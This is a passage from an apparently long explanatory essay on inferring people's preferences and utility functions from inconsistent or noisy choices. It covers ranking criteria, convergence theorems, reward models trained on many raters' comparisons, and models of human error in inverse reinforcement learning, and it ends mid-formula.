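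The computation is much easier than Kemeny's. The number of steps needed to find the utilities grows as the cube of the number of options. Finding which cycles make up the remainder is harder, and can take a number of steps proportional to the ninth power of the number of options.

### Should one flatten a cycle or break it?

*Inferring utility functions from locally non-transitive preferences* tested how a small neural network handles contradictory comparisons. The network learned from comparisons between items in an ordered list, using the Bradley-Terry formula. When every comparison was correct, it learned utilities that rose by about the same amount from each item to the next. When about 10 per cent of the answers were random, it still recovered the right order. An ordinary sorting algorithm might not have, because it may never recover from a wrong comparison.

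The author then made some of the preferences circular. The network still approximated the original utilities reasonably well, but it placed the utilities of items near the loop closer together than they had been. The author found this encouraging because if someone cannot reliably tell two outcomes apart, perhaps they are about equally good for her.

Some readers wondered why the experiment needed a neural network, since with so few items one could store a utility for each, or update the scores after every comparison as in chess ratings. The author replied that a network can also estimate the utility of an item it has never seen, from its similarity to others. Another reader suggested the Hodge decomposition, which gives a unique answer without training. MichaelA and JustinShovelain (2020), in *Using vector fields to visualise preferences and make them consistent*, had already discussed a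 related approach that represents preferences as arrows.

But commenters pointed out that the Hodge decomposition does not generally give the ranking with the fewest contradictions. One of them gave the example of somebody who prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla. A coach who follows the Hodge decomposition would tell her to regard the three flavours as equally good, while a coach who minimises contradictions would tell her to reverse one preference and keep the other two. The commenter thought the choice depended on whether she minds more about breaking the cycle at an arbitrary point or about losing all three preferences.

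If all three preferences are equally strong, it is hard to justify breaking the cycle in any particular place. The woman's preference for mint over vanilla is the weakest, at six to four, so there is a reason to overrule it, though another preference could have been the weakest if she had chosen differently a couple of times. Flattening the utilities, however, leaves no reason to serve her chocolate instead of mint if the shop runs out of vanilla, even though she chose chocolate seven times out of ten. If the shop runs out of chocolate, either coach's advice leads to serving her vanilla, which she turned down for mint six times out of ten.

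Jiang and colleagues recommend minimising the absolute errors in the margins instead of their squares when a few comparisons may be badly wrong, but this doesn't decide between flattening the woman's cycle and breaking it. Her errors have to add up to 1.2 around the circle, and any way of sharing out that 1.2 gives the same total absolute error as long as none of the errors is negative. Giving 0.4 to each pair, which flattens the cycle, is therefore as good by this criterion as putting all 1.2 on mint and vanilla, which breaks it.

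### Gambles

Most of these fits use choices between guaranteed outcomes, but a utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense must also represent preferences over gambles. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest using the swaps index but allowing only rankings that some expected utility function could produce. This restriction can change the inferred ranking even for options that seem unrelated.

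They give an example equivalent to ten choices between lotteries. Someone chooses x over y four times, y from a menu of x, y and w three times, and w over z three times. Without any restriction, the best ranking is x, y, w, z, which needs three swaps. Now suppose that, for these lotteries, expected utility theory requires x to rank above y if and only if z ranks above w. The best ranking becomes y, x, w, z, which needs four swaps. The three choices of w over z have reversed the order of x and y. This is a sensible use of evidence if the person accepts the theory, but if she stands by Allais's choices, the restriction may replace one of her actual preferences with one she doesn't hold.

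A more general repair seems difficult. In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the forum writer niplav represents preferences over outcomes that are certain as a directed graph, then either makes the fewest changes needed to remove all cycles or applies the Hodge decomposition. For lotteries, niplav tried two representations of inconsistent preferences and found neither satisfactory.

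### A best fit may describe very little

Some ranking always has the fewest contradictions, and a least-squares fit always exists. The Bradley-Terry model also has a best fit unless a utility diverges to infinity. So finding a best fit is no evidence that the person's preferences resemble the ones it describes. A commenter on the neural-network experiment made this point, and the post's author suggested comparing the fitted utility function with a coin flip.

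A ranking fits the woman's choices little better than it would fit coin tosses. The best ranking contradicts 11 of her 30 choices. Any ranking and its reverse contradict 30 choices between them, so the best ranking can never contradict more than 15. If she had tossed a coin for every scoop, the best ranking would contradict about 11.5 choices on average, and 11 or fewer about 45 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit is also poor, making her choices only about 1.5 times as probable as coin-tossing does. If we drop the utilities and give each pair its own probability, we can make her choices 19 times as probable as coin-tossing does, though some of that improvement comes from having more numbers to adjust.

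A bad fit does not imply that the choices are random. Tversky's employer prefers the applicant with the higher IQ score, unless the scores are close, in which case he prefers the more experienced one. He makes the same choice every time, but his margins form a perfect cycle, so Bradley-Terry gives his three applicants equal utility and predicts even odds for every pair. His rule, which can be described in one sentence, would predict every choice correctly. Jiang and colleagues similarly warn against treating the cyclic part as noise, because if it is large, there is no reason to think the ranking is more informative than the cycle.

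If the observer allows ties, an even less informative fit is possible. Someone who is indifferent between all the options could choose any of them without contradicting herself, so total indifference fits every possible set of choices perfectly. For this reason, Apesteguia and Ballester rule out ties unless the options have some known order, such as more of a good being better than less.

Some methods leave some pairs of options unranked. In *The transitive core*, Nishimura (2018) infers that someone truly prefers x to y only if her other choices are consistent with that preference. Anything she finds no better than y must also be no better than x, and anything at least as good as x must also be at least as good as y. None of the three comparisons in the woman's majority choices meets this test. For example, she usually chooses vanilla over chocolate and chocolate over mint, but not vanilla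 over mint. The method therefore leaves all three flavours unranked, which seems a fair summary of thirty such choices but doesn't help much in deciding what to serve her.

*Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic, 2022) drops the assumption that a single utility function lies behind the choices. Its model learns a preference for each pair of items and can represent cycles, so it could learn that she tends to take mint over vanilla as well as vanilla over chocolate. The model is better for predicting her next choice between two flavours, but a cycle does not identify a best flavour when all three are on the menu. A commenter on the neural-network post found it somewhat frightening to approximate highly inconsistent preferences with a utility function, and suggested that an AI system should perhaps point out the inconsistencies and ask people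 to resolve them. The woman might then explain that she only likes mint after a heavy meal, which no model could have learned from the thirty choices.

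## When the best fit converges as choices accumulate

We can't learn much about a woman's taste in ice cream from thirty choices. If she keeps choosing for years and her habits stay the same, the best-fitting ranking or utility function will usually converge. Whether it converges to what she really prefers depends mostly on her choosing the better of two options more than half the time.

### Choices without mistakes

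Someone who never makes mistakes and is never indifferent reveals his whole ranking of three flavours in at most three choices. His preferences over infinitely many options, such as all possible combinations of salary and holiday, are harder to learn because any finite set of questions leaves most of the options untested. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2021) imagine an experimenter, Alice, who offers her subject, Bob, one pair of options after another. After each answer, she picks a preference that fits all his choices so far. The paper works out when her picks must approach his true preference.

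Fitting every answer doesn't guarantee that the inferred preference converges to the true one. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017), an early version of the paper, gives an example in which the options are the numbers from 0 to 1. Bob always prefers the larger number, and Alice asks only about fractions strictly between 0 and 1. If she somehow had his answers about all these fractions, she could conclude that he likes 1 at least as much as 0, assuming his preference has no sudden jumps. But after any finite number of answers, there is a smallest fraction she has asked about. A preference that starts high at 0, falls sharply before that fraction and then climbs steadily fits all of Bob's answers, and it can rank 0 above 1. Alice can therefore wrongly infer that Bob prefers 0 to 1, however many questions she asks.

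Whatever Bob prefers, Alice can pick preferences that fit his answers perfectly at every stage but get closer and closer to total indifference. These preferences zigzag more and more finely between the tested options, until near any two options there are two others that the preferences rank in the opposite order.

To rule this out, Chambers and colleagues require preferences to be *locally strict*: whenever x is at least as good as y, some option as close as you like to x is strictly better than some option as close as you like to y. If Bob always wants more money, he may be indifferent between two jobs, but an extra penny on either salary would make him prefer that job. Total indifference is not locally strict, because no small change to the options creates a strict preference. The set of preferences that Alice considers must also be closed, which means that it contains the limit of every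 converging sequence of its members. A sequence in a closed set of locally strict preferences cannot converge to total indifference, because the set would then have to contain total indifference, which is not locally strict.

Suppose Alice uses such a set, Bob's preference is in it, and her questions eventually cover the whole range of options closely enough. Then, given some technical conditions on the options, she can pick any preference that fits Bob's answers at each stage, and her picks will converge to his true preference. Any two different preferences in her set disagree about some question she will eventually ask, and Bob's answer rules out at least one of them.

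The theorem covers expected utility, as long as Alice excludes total indifference. It also covers consumers who always want more of every good. If Bob is such a consumer, Alice knows some of his preferences before she asks him anything, which makes it much easier to restrict the set. She can't always know preferences in advance. It would be unreasonable to assume that everyone ranks ice cream flavours in the same order, or schools, an example Chambers and colleagues mention when discussing the allocation of school places.

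The theorem doesn't guarantee that the limit is fully coherent, even if every preference in the sequence is. In one of their examples, the limit ranks one bundle of goods as equal to several others that are not equal to each other. Alice can prevent this by limiting how steeply utility may rise or fall with the quantity of each good.

### Choices with mistakes

If Bob makes mistakes, there may be no preference in Alice's set that fits all his answers. She can pick the one that contradicts the fewest of them, which is Kemeny's criterion. Chambers and colleagues prove that this estimate converges to Bob's true preference as his answers accumulate, if the earlier conditions on her set of preferences hold along with three others. Alice must draw the questions at random from the whole range of options, pairs between which Bob is indifferent must almost never come up, and he must be more likely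 to choose the better option than the worse one in every other pair. His error rate may vary from pair to pair in almost any way, and Alice doesn't need to know it. The Bradley-Terry model assumes much more, since it specifies the probability of a mistake for every difference in utility.

To see why the "more than half" condition matters so much, suppose that x is better than y and Bob chooses x with probability q. A preference that ranks the two correctly contradicts his answer with probability 1 − q, and one that ranks them wrongly contradicts it with probability q. On average, then, the wrong ranking costs

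q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

extra contradictions each time such a question comes up. On pairs that both preferences rank the same way, they do equally well. If q is above one half for every pair, any preference that differs from Bob's has a higher average number of contradictions and loses in the long run. If q is exactly one half, the answers carry no information about which option is better. If q is below one half, the wrong ranking has the advantage.

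Convergence takes longer when the advantage is smaller. If Bob chooses the better of two flavours 60 per cent of the time, about 65 choices give a 95 per cent chance that he has picked it more often than the other. If he chooses it 51 per cent of the time, reaching the same chance takes about 6,800 choices.

With infinitely many options, Alice also has to distinguish Bob's preference from others very close to it. Chambers and colleagues measure the difficulty by r(η), the smallest advantage that Bob's true preference can have, in its probability of agreeing with his next answer, over any preference at least a distance η away. Suppose that Alice wants to get within η of the truth with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number of choices she needs is at most proportional to

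ln(1/δ) / r(η)².

This bound requires a limit on how flexible her set of preferences is. Specifically, the set must have a finite *VC dimension*, a standard measure of complexity in machine learning. The VC dimension is the largest number of questions for which the set can fit every possible pattern of answers. Without this limit, the estimate still converges, but the bound no longer guarantees how fast.

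For expected utility over lotteries with d prizes, if Alice draws the lotteries uniformly at random, the bound grows in proportion to

(1/η)^(8(d − 1) + 4k) × ln(1/δ).

k describes what happens to Bob's error rate as two lotteries become almost equally good. It is 0 if the rate stays clearly below one half, and 1 if the rate approaches one half in proportion to the difference in utility, as it does under noisy rationality. Reducing the risk of failure, δ, from 5 per cent to 0.25 per cent only doubles the bound. Increasing precision raises the bound far more. With three prizes, halving η multiplies it by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, if k = 0, and by more than a million if k = 1. These are upper bounds, so Alice may need far fewer choices in practice, but they are too large to guarantee her a precise answer within a human lifetime.

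### From rankings to utilities

Even if Alice's preferences converge to Bob's, the utility functions she uses to represent them may not converge to his. Suppose her functions all give vanilla a utility of 1, but give chocolate 0.9, then 0.99, then 0.999, and so on. Each function correctly ranks vanilla above chocolate, but in the limit the two are equal. *Recovering Utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that this can happen even if Alice rescales each function in a seemingly sensible way, such as fixing the overall size of its list of utilities.

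The problem disappears for many models of choice between uncertain payments if the smallest payment always has utility 0 and the largest always has utility 1. If the preferences converge, so do the utilities and, under expected utility, the probabilities Bob gives to uncertain events. This depends on knowing that he prefers more money to less.

Chambers and colleagues also prove a result for noisy choices between bundles of goods. They define the utility of a bundle as the quantity u such that having u of every good is as good as having the bundle. Alice picks the utility function that agrees with the most choices. If the VC dimension is finite and there is a common limit on how steeply the possible utility functions can change, her error with n choices and d goods shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d)). With two goods, she needs 16 times as many choices to halve the bound on her error.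 If she assumes instead that doubling two bundles never changes which one Bob prefers, she needs 256 times as many.

However, this result requires Bob's error rate to stay below some fixed level under one half, even for bundles that are almost equally good. Noisy rationality does not meet this requirement, because a noisily rational person errs almost half the time when the difference in utility is tiny.

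### When a bias wins the majority

The woman at the lunch counter chooses crisps 70 per cent of the time. If salad is better for her by her own standards, she chooses the better option only 30 per cent of the time, so the "more than half" condition fails and the fit converges on ranking crisps higher. The chance that she chooses salad at most of ten lunches is about 5 per cent, and the chance that she does so at most of a hundred is less than one in 100,000. After 10,000 lunches, an observer would know her long-run share of crisps to within about one percentage point but would still wrongly rank crisps above salad.

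The observer can't detect the problem from her tally of lunches, because the condition compares her choices with her true preference, which the observer is trying to infer. Chambers and colleagues' theorem is useful if there is some other reason to believe she usually chooses what is better for her.

The condition is sufficient for convergence to the truth, but not always necessary. Suppose the woman in the ice cream shop truly ranks vanilla over chocolate over mint. In the long run she chooses vanilla over chocolate 80 per cent of the time and chocolate over mint 70 per cent of the time, but she chooses vanilla over mint only 40 per cent of the time because the mint is nearest the till. If all three pairs come up equally often, the true ranking still contradicts the fewest of her choices, since the other two pairs outweigh the biased one.

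A stronger bias in one comparison can make the inference about another wrong. If she chose vanilla over mint less than 30 per cent of the time, the best ranking would become mint, vanilla, chocolate. This ranking is wrong about vanilla and mint, and also about chocolate and mint, even though she chooses correctly between those two 70 per cent of the time.

### Larger menus and other kinds of mistake

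Apesteguia and Ballester prove a similar theorem for menus of any size, using the swaps index, which counts the options on the menu that a ranking places above the chosen one. The theorem assumes *monotonicity*, which requires that, for every pair of options, the person chooses the better one at least as often as the worse one from menus that contain both, and strictly more often if she has ever faced a menu of just those two. Under this condition, her true ranking minimises the number of swaps, and it is the only ranking that does so if the data also include every possible menu.

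The proof corrects a wrong ranking one pair at a time. Any wrong ranking contains two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them changes the number of swaps only for menus that contain both, and only when she chose one of the two. The exchange saves one swap each time she chose the better option and adds one each time she chose the worse. By monotonicity, she chose the better option at least as often as the worse, so the total number of swaps cannot rise. Repeating this step produces the true ranking, so no other ranking can have a lower total.

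The condition allows the worse option to win on some menus. Suppose a man's true ranking is vanilla, chocolate, mint. He chooses ten times between chocolate and mint, and takes mint six times. He also chooses twenty times from all three flavours, taking vanilla 13 times, chocolate 5 times and mint twice. In total he has chosen chocolate nine times and mint eight times, which satisfies monotonicity. The true ranking needs 15 swaps, and the ranking vanilla, mint, chocolate needs 16. Counting contradicted choices instead would favour the wrong ranking, which contradicts 11 choices while the true ranking contradicts 13. Apesteguia and Ballester prefer swaps to the older measure by Houtman and Maks for the same reason, since that measure can fail to recover the true ranking even when monotonicity holds.

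Several common error models imply monotonicity. One adds an independent random error to the utility of each option, with the same distribution for every option on the menu. In another, people choose their favourite more than half the time and otherwise pick one of the other options at random. In a third, choosing carefully takes effort, which people weigh against the benefit of a better choice.

The main exception Apesteguia and Ballester discuss is somebody who overlooks options. Suppose a customer likes vanilla best, but the tub is at the back of the freezer and she notices it only 30 per cent of the time. If she always notices mint, she takes mint 70 per cent of the time when the shop has only those two flavours, and the swaps index wrongly ranks mint above vanilla. For such cases they propose a version of the index that does not treat all options alike.

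Lu and Netzer extend the theorem to consumers who divide a budget between goods. Since there are infinitely many affordable bundles, they measure the area (or volume) of the bundles that a preference ranks above the chosen one, instead of counting them. If a consumer chooses completely at random from everything she can afford, this area is on average half the total under any preference. Such mistakes add the same amount to every preference's misfit, so they don't change which preference fits best. If she sometimes chooses this way and otherwise chooses optimally, her true preference is therefore a best fit. With data at all possible prices, it is the only best fit among preferences that meet some regularity conditions. Choices that follow a version of noisy rationality for budgets also satisfy monotonicity.

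Convergence can fail when the mistakes are more realistic. For example, a person may always spend her whole budget but choose at random among the bundles that use it up. The preference that best fits such choices from a single budget is indifference between all those bundles, even if she strongly prefers one of them. If all her mistakes are of this kind, the observer can avoid the problem by treating her choice as a decision about how much to spend on one good, with the rest going on the other. This doesn't work if she sometimes leaves money unspent as well.

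Lu and Netzer also consider someone buying insurance whose aversion to risk varies evenly above and below its true level from one occasion to the next. Her purchases still cluster towards the higher levels of insurance, because the amount she buys does not rise in a straight line with her aversion to risk. Every best-fitting utility function in the family they consider is at least as risk-averse as she is on her most cautious occasion.

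Monotonicity also fails if people usually stick with a default that isn't their favourite, and it can fail if learning about the options takes effort. A customer who usually likes vanilla best may order it without reading the menu, even on a day when she would prefer mint. This can be sensible if reading the menu is tedious enough.

All these results about the swaps index assume that the observer knows the exact probability of each choice, which Lu and Netzer admit is a heroic assumption. With finitely many options, more data bring the observed shares closer to these probabilities, so the best-fitting ranking converges to the true one if the true one is the only ranking that fits the probabilities best. More data don't help if the probabilities violate the condition and another ranking fits them better.

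### How the questions affect the answer

If a true ranking exists and a person chooses the better option in every pair more than half the time, Kemeny's criterion recovers that ranking in the long run, regardless of how often each pair comes up, as long as they all do. The mix of questions matters more when no ranking or utility function fits exactly, which statisticians call *misspecification*.

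Suppose the shares in the woman's ice cream choices never change, so her margins stay at 0.6 for vanilla over chocolate, 0.4 for chocolate over mint and 0.2 for mint over vanilla. If she is asked about each pair equally often, least squares splits the total error of 1.2 evenly among the three pairs, and chocolate and mint tie.

Now suppose the shop asks her to choose between vanilla and chocolate ten times as often as between the other pairs. An error on that pair then counts ten times as much, so least squares makes it a tenth as large as the others. The errors become about 0.06 for vanilla and chocolate and 0.57 for each of the other pairs. The fitted difference between chocolate and mint is 0.4 − 0.57, so mint moves from a tie to 0.17 above chocolate, even though the woman hasn't changed her mind and still chooses chocolate over mint seven times out of ten.

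The ranking that contradicts the fewest choices also depends on which questions the shop asks. If it asks about each pair equally often, that ranking is vanilla, chocolate, mint. If it asks about mint and vanilla three times as often as about each of the other pairs, this ranking contradicts 23 of every 50 choices, while mint, vanilla, chocolate contradicts 21, so mint moves from last place to first. In both cases the fit converges, but that isn't enough to show that it has succeeded, because an observer who saw the same woman answer a different list of questions would see the estimates settle somewhere else.

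### Pooling many people's choices

AI developers usually train Bradley-Terry reward models on comparisons from many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what such a model learns from unlimited data. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the comparisons but isn't available to the model, such as who was choosing, what instructions she was following, or whether she had just eaten a heavy meal.

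They prove that the model ranks options by their *Borda count*, which is, apart from a constant factor, the average probability that an option wins a comparison with another option. The result assumes that all pairs come up equally often, that the model can give each option any utility, and that the fit includes a penalty on extreme utilities. If the penalty is tiny, the best fit predicts almost exactly as many wins for each option as it really gets. Options with higher utilities have more predicted wins, so the order of the utilities must match the order of the wins.

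The option that the reward model ranks first may not be the one most people prefer. Suppose that six people rank A over B over C, and four rank B over C over A. A beats each of the others 60 per cent of the time, so its average win rate is 60 per cent. B beats A only 40 per cent of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70 per cent. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although six of the ten people prefer A. If C had been left out of the comparisons, the model would have ranked A first.

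The six could get their way by pretending to prefer C to B. B would then win only 40 per cent of its comparisons with C, its average would fall to 40 per cent, and A would come first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people who know how the training works have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way. The model would then converge to a ranking based on insincere answers.

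Borda count also doesn't reflect how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose these users make up 80 per cent and would each gain 1 unit of utility from other information, while the other 20 per cent would each gain 10 from reading about the grant. The average gain is 2 for information about the grant and 0.8 for the alternative, but the alternative wins 80 per cent of comparisons. The reward model therefore learns to score the alternative higher, and further comparisons won't change this. A least-squares fit to numerical ratings would instead converge to the average utilities, if people could report their utilities accurately and on a common scale.

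Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting such conflicts by estimating a probability distribution over each option's utility instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had compared responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no labels showing which. The method identified the responses on which the two goals conflicted. Penalising responses with uncertain utilities also made the model much less likely to favour harmful answers to "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training.

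*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) objects that a separate distribution for each option does not record which preferences belong to the same person. For example, the rankings of Ann, Ben and Cal put each flavour first once, second once and last once, so a Bradley-Terry model trained on their pooled choices converges to equal utilities for all three flavours, even though none of the three people is indifferent. If they feel equally strongly, the distributions for the three flavours are also identical. An observer who knew which choices were Ann's would only need to see her choose between each pair of flavours to know that she should have vanilla.

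## Choosing a model of human error

The woman at the lunch counter takes crisps over salad 70 times out of 100, and what an AI system should order for her depends on whether and how she makes mistakes. If she slips at random, she likes crisps better, and the system should always order crisps. If the smell of the fryer tempts her away from what she wants, she may like salad better, in which case the system should always order salad. If she always chooses well, but for reasons that nobody recorded, such as what she had for breakfast, the system should let her choose. All three explanations can fit her record equally well.

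This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" of inferring what people want. Predicting her lunches more accurately would not help to choose among the three explanations, because they all predict the same lunches. He also doubts that anyone can write down the right model. Human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If there is a principled answer to what the brain is optimising, it is probably something like reproductive success, which people do not want an AI system to pursue for them. He expects that fully describing how people depart from rationality would be about as hard as fully describing human behaviour.

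In the meantime, researchers have to assume some model of human error. These models range from a single number for how often people make mistakes to a neural network that learns how people plan.

### Noisy rationality

The usual assumption is that the probability of an action a is proportional to

exp(α × expected return of a),

where the expected return is the total reward the person can expect from that action and everything that follows it. At α = 0 she chooses at random, and as α grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action. (Many papers write β instead of α.) For a choice between two lunches, this is the Bradley-Terry model with an adjustable amount of noise. For a driver choosing a turning, the expected return includes the rest of the journey. *Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward function that makes the whole record of behaviour most probable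 under this rule.

For the lunches, the best fit satisfies

α × (utility of crisps − utility of salad) = log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

If α is 1, crisps are ahead by 0.85, and if α is 10, they are ahead by 0.085. This ambiguity doesn't matter as long as α is the same everywhere, because the unit of utility is arbitrary. But if α could be −1, salad would be ahead by 0.85. Noisy rationality excludes negative values, so crisps come first because of an assumption that the lunch data doesn't test.

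It also matters whether people are more careful on some occasions than on others. Suppose the woman is in a hurry at lunch, with α = 0.5, and takes her time at dinner, with α = 2. At lunch she prefers one dish by 1 unit and chooses it 62 per cent of the time. At dinner she prefers one dish by only 0.5 units but chooses it 73 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes α = 1 for both meals will infer a difference of 0.5 at lunch and 1 at dinner. An AI system that could improve only one of her meals would then choose dinner, although getting the better dish at lunch would benefit her more.

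### Mistakes or unrecorded reasons?

Economists use the same formula but usually don't think of the noise as error. Rawat and Rust explain that economists assume each action has an extra reward that the person can see and the observer cannot, and that the person always takes the action with the highest total reward. If the hidden rewards follow a type 1 extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, her choices look exactly like noisy rationality to the observer, and α is larger when the hidden rewards vary less. In inverse reinforcement learning, the formula comes from a bonus for behaving unpredictably, and Rawat and Rust do not see why people would value unpredictability.

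The two interpretations use the same formula and the same hundred lunches, but they can lead to opposite advice. Let α be 1, and let salad be worth 0 on average and crisps 0.85. If the 30 salads were slips, the woman gets 0.7 × 0.85 ≈ 0.59 per lunch, and a system that always orders crisps raises this to 0.85. If she had hidden reasons, she gets log(exp(0.85) + 1) ≈ 1.20 per lunch, because she takes salad on the days when it is better. Always ordering crisps then lowers her average to 0.85.

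*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example. Suppose treatment A is best for the quarter of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for the rest. The doctors always choose correctly, but the dataset leaves out blood pressure. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning may infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time.

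The method measures how much information would have to be missing for the doctors to be nearly always right. It first fits a reward function to the recorded information in the usual way, then holds that function fixed and searches for small adjustments to each patient's rewards that make the doctors' actions look close to optimal. The total size of the adjustments indicates how much information may be missing.

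In a simulated navigation task, travellers turned left or right depending on a fact that the observer could not see. The ordinary method predicted 67.9 per cent of actions correctly around the turning, and the adjustments raised this to 99.6 per cent. The average size of the adjustments was 1.2 when one hidden fact governed one turning, 1.1 when one fact governed two turnings, and 2.7 when two facts each governed one turning. The adjustments therefore grew with the amount of hidden information rather than with the number of decisions it affected.

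Benac and colleagues also applied the method to real records of treatment for low blood pressure in intensive care. When the observer knew only how much time had passed, the ordinary method matched 54.8 per cent of the clinicians' choices. When the observer also knew all 14 recorded clinical variables, it matched 63.2 per cent. Adjustments raised both figures to around 90 per cent, but the average adjustment was smaller with the clinical variables (5.6) than without them (13.7).

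The 90 per cent is weak evidence that the doctors had good reasons. The method has up to 120 adjustable numbers for each stay in intensive care, and it sets them after seeing the treatments, although a penalty keeps most of them close to zero. It would make the same kind of adjustment for a doctor who gave the wrong drug by mistake as for one who had noticed something at the bedside. Benac and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the doctors are experts. Someone who trusts the records more than the doctors could reasonably conclude that some of the treatments were wrong.

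### Specific biases

Another approach is to specify which mistakes people make. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) mentions a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Under noisy rationality, the smoking would be evidence that she wants to smoke. The paper's model can also explain such behaviour by false beliefs or by *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overvalue whatever is available soon.

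Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $110 tomorrow counts as $55, so the person would rather have $100 now. But $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23 and $110 in 31 days as $3.44, so she prefers the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

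Evans and colleagues distinguish between people who foresee such changes of mind and people who don't. In their main scenario, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route but goes into a donut shop on the way. This makes little sense if she wanted a donut all along, since another branch of the shop was closer to where she started. Beth has similar preferences but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop.

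A simplified version with one donut shop shows how Alice's route reveals her preferences. Suppose a donut is worth 6 to her, k is 1, the shop is three steps from the start and the café is four. At the start the donut counts as 6/4 = 1.5, so she heads for the café only if its value divided by 5 is more than 1.5, meaning the café is worth more than 7.5. At the door of the shop the donut counts as 6 and the café as half its value, so she gives in only if the café is worth less than 12. If she heads for the café but gives in at the shop, and the observer is right about k and the donut's value, the café must be worth between 7.5 and 12.

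In reality the observer doesn't know k. Evans and colleagues' program computes how probable the observed route would be under each of many combinations of utilities, beliefs, bias strength and noise, then uses Bayes' rule to get a posterior over the combinations. Often several explanations remain plausible. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have been avoiding donuts, or may have wanted noodles without knowing the shop was closed.

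In another scenario, someone eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once, taking the long way to the café. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the café trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with the ones people made. In the first experiment, 120 participants saw Alice's or Beth's route after two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café, and rated four explanations. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. In the second, 31 people explained Alice's route and 40 explained Beth's in their own words, without having seen any earlier trips. The same three kinds of explanation ranked as most plausible for the program and the participants, and false beliefs and ordinary preferences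 ranked above temptation for both. In the third, 50 people saw the three meals, and 54 per cent of their answers favoured the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 50 per cent.

These results suggest that the program explains behaviour roughly as people do. They cannot show that its explanations are correct, because Alice and Beth are invented and have no preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues accept that the field needs a better standard than human judgement. Their model also assumes that a person's undiscounted utilities are what she really wants. If the pleasure of a donut now really is worth more than a better lunch later, then Alice made no mistake at the door of the shop, but she did when she set off for the café.

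### When a bias is informative

People's biases may help an observer who knows about them. *Human irrationality* (2021) illustrates this with a person near a hole who can try for either of two rewards, which lie in different directions. A rational person moves away from the hole, whichever reward is larger. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the larger one, so the observer learns which it is.

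Suppose the observer initially thinks either reward is equally likely to be the larger. If a rational person moves away, both probabilities stay at 50 per cent. If the observer knows the person is an optimist who goes for the larger reward nine times out of ten, a move upwards raises the probability that the upper reward is larger to 90 per cent. But an observer who thinks the person is rational apart from random slips will treat the move as a slip and learn much less from it.

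Alice's route is informative for a similar reason. If she had no bias and went to the place she liked best, her arrival at the café would show only that it was worth more than 6 to her. Because she set off for the café and then gave in, an observer who knows about her bias can also infer that it is worth less than 12.

### Learning the error model from data

Any list of biases is probably incomplete, so another approach is to have a neural network learn how people plan. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried this with a *differentiable planner*. Such a planner's choices change smoothly as its internal settings change, so ordinary training methods can adjust it to match someone's behaviour.

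Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could lead to better inferences about rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But a differentiable planner plans less accurately than an exact one, and the loss from this was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, AI systems would need to combine flexible learning with existing knowledge of human biases.

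Better networks may reduce the loss of accuracy. A more basic difficulty is that a sufficiently flexible planner can explain the behaviour whatever the reward function is. For example, it could learn the rule "choose crisps 70 per cent of the time, whatever she wants", which fits the lunches perfectly and is compatible with any preference. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't rule out such explanations.

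The observer therefore needs some situations in which the person's goal is already known. For example, the observer could watch the woman play a game for money, assume she wants to win as much as possible, and see what kinds of mistakes she makes. To apply the result at the lunch counter, the observer must also assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes there, even though nothing in the game corresponds to the fryer.

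### The cost of a wrong model

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) shows that assuming noisy rationality can give badly wrong results when most people don't know the best option. In its simulation, travellers had to reach one corner of a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could move them to other squares. In one version, each traveller knew about only one portal and otherwise followed the best route without portals. At most one of the 20 travellers would use any given portal, even if it was a good shortcut. Maximum-entropy inference tends to give high rewards to common behaviour, so it rated the long way round as desirable.

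The score was the difference in value, under the inferred reward function, between the highest-rated route and the truly best one, so 0 would be perfect. The maximum-entropy method scored 0.564 with one traveller and 0.550 with 20, so the extra data barely helped. In another version, each new traveller knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth knew them all. The score still only improved from 0.594 to 0.330, because the method fitted the twentieth traveller's routes together with everyone else's.

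Their alternative doesn't specify how people make mistakes, but limits how much they can lose by them. For each traveller, it keeps only the reward functions under which

best possible return − that traveller's return ≤ ε,

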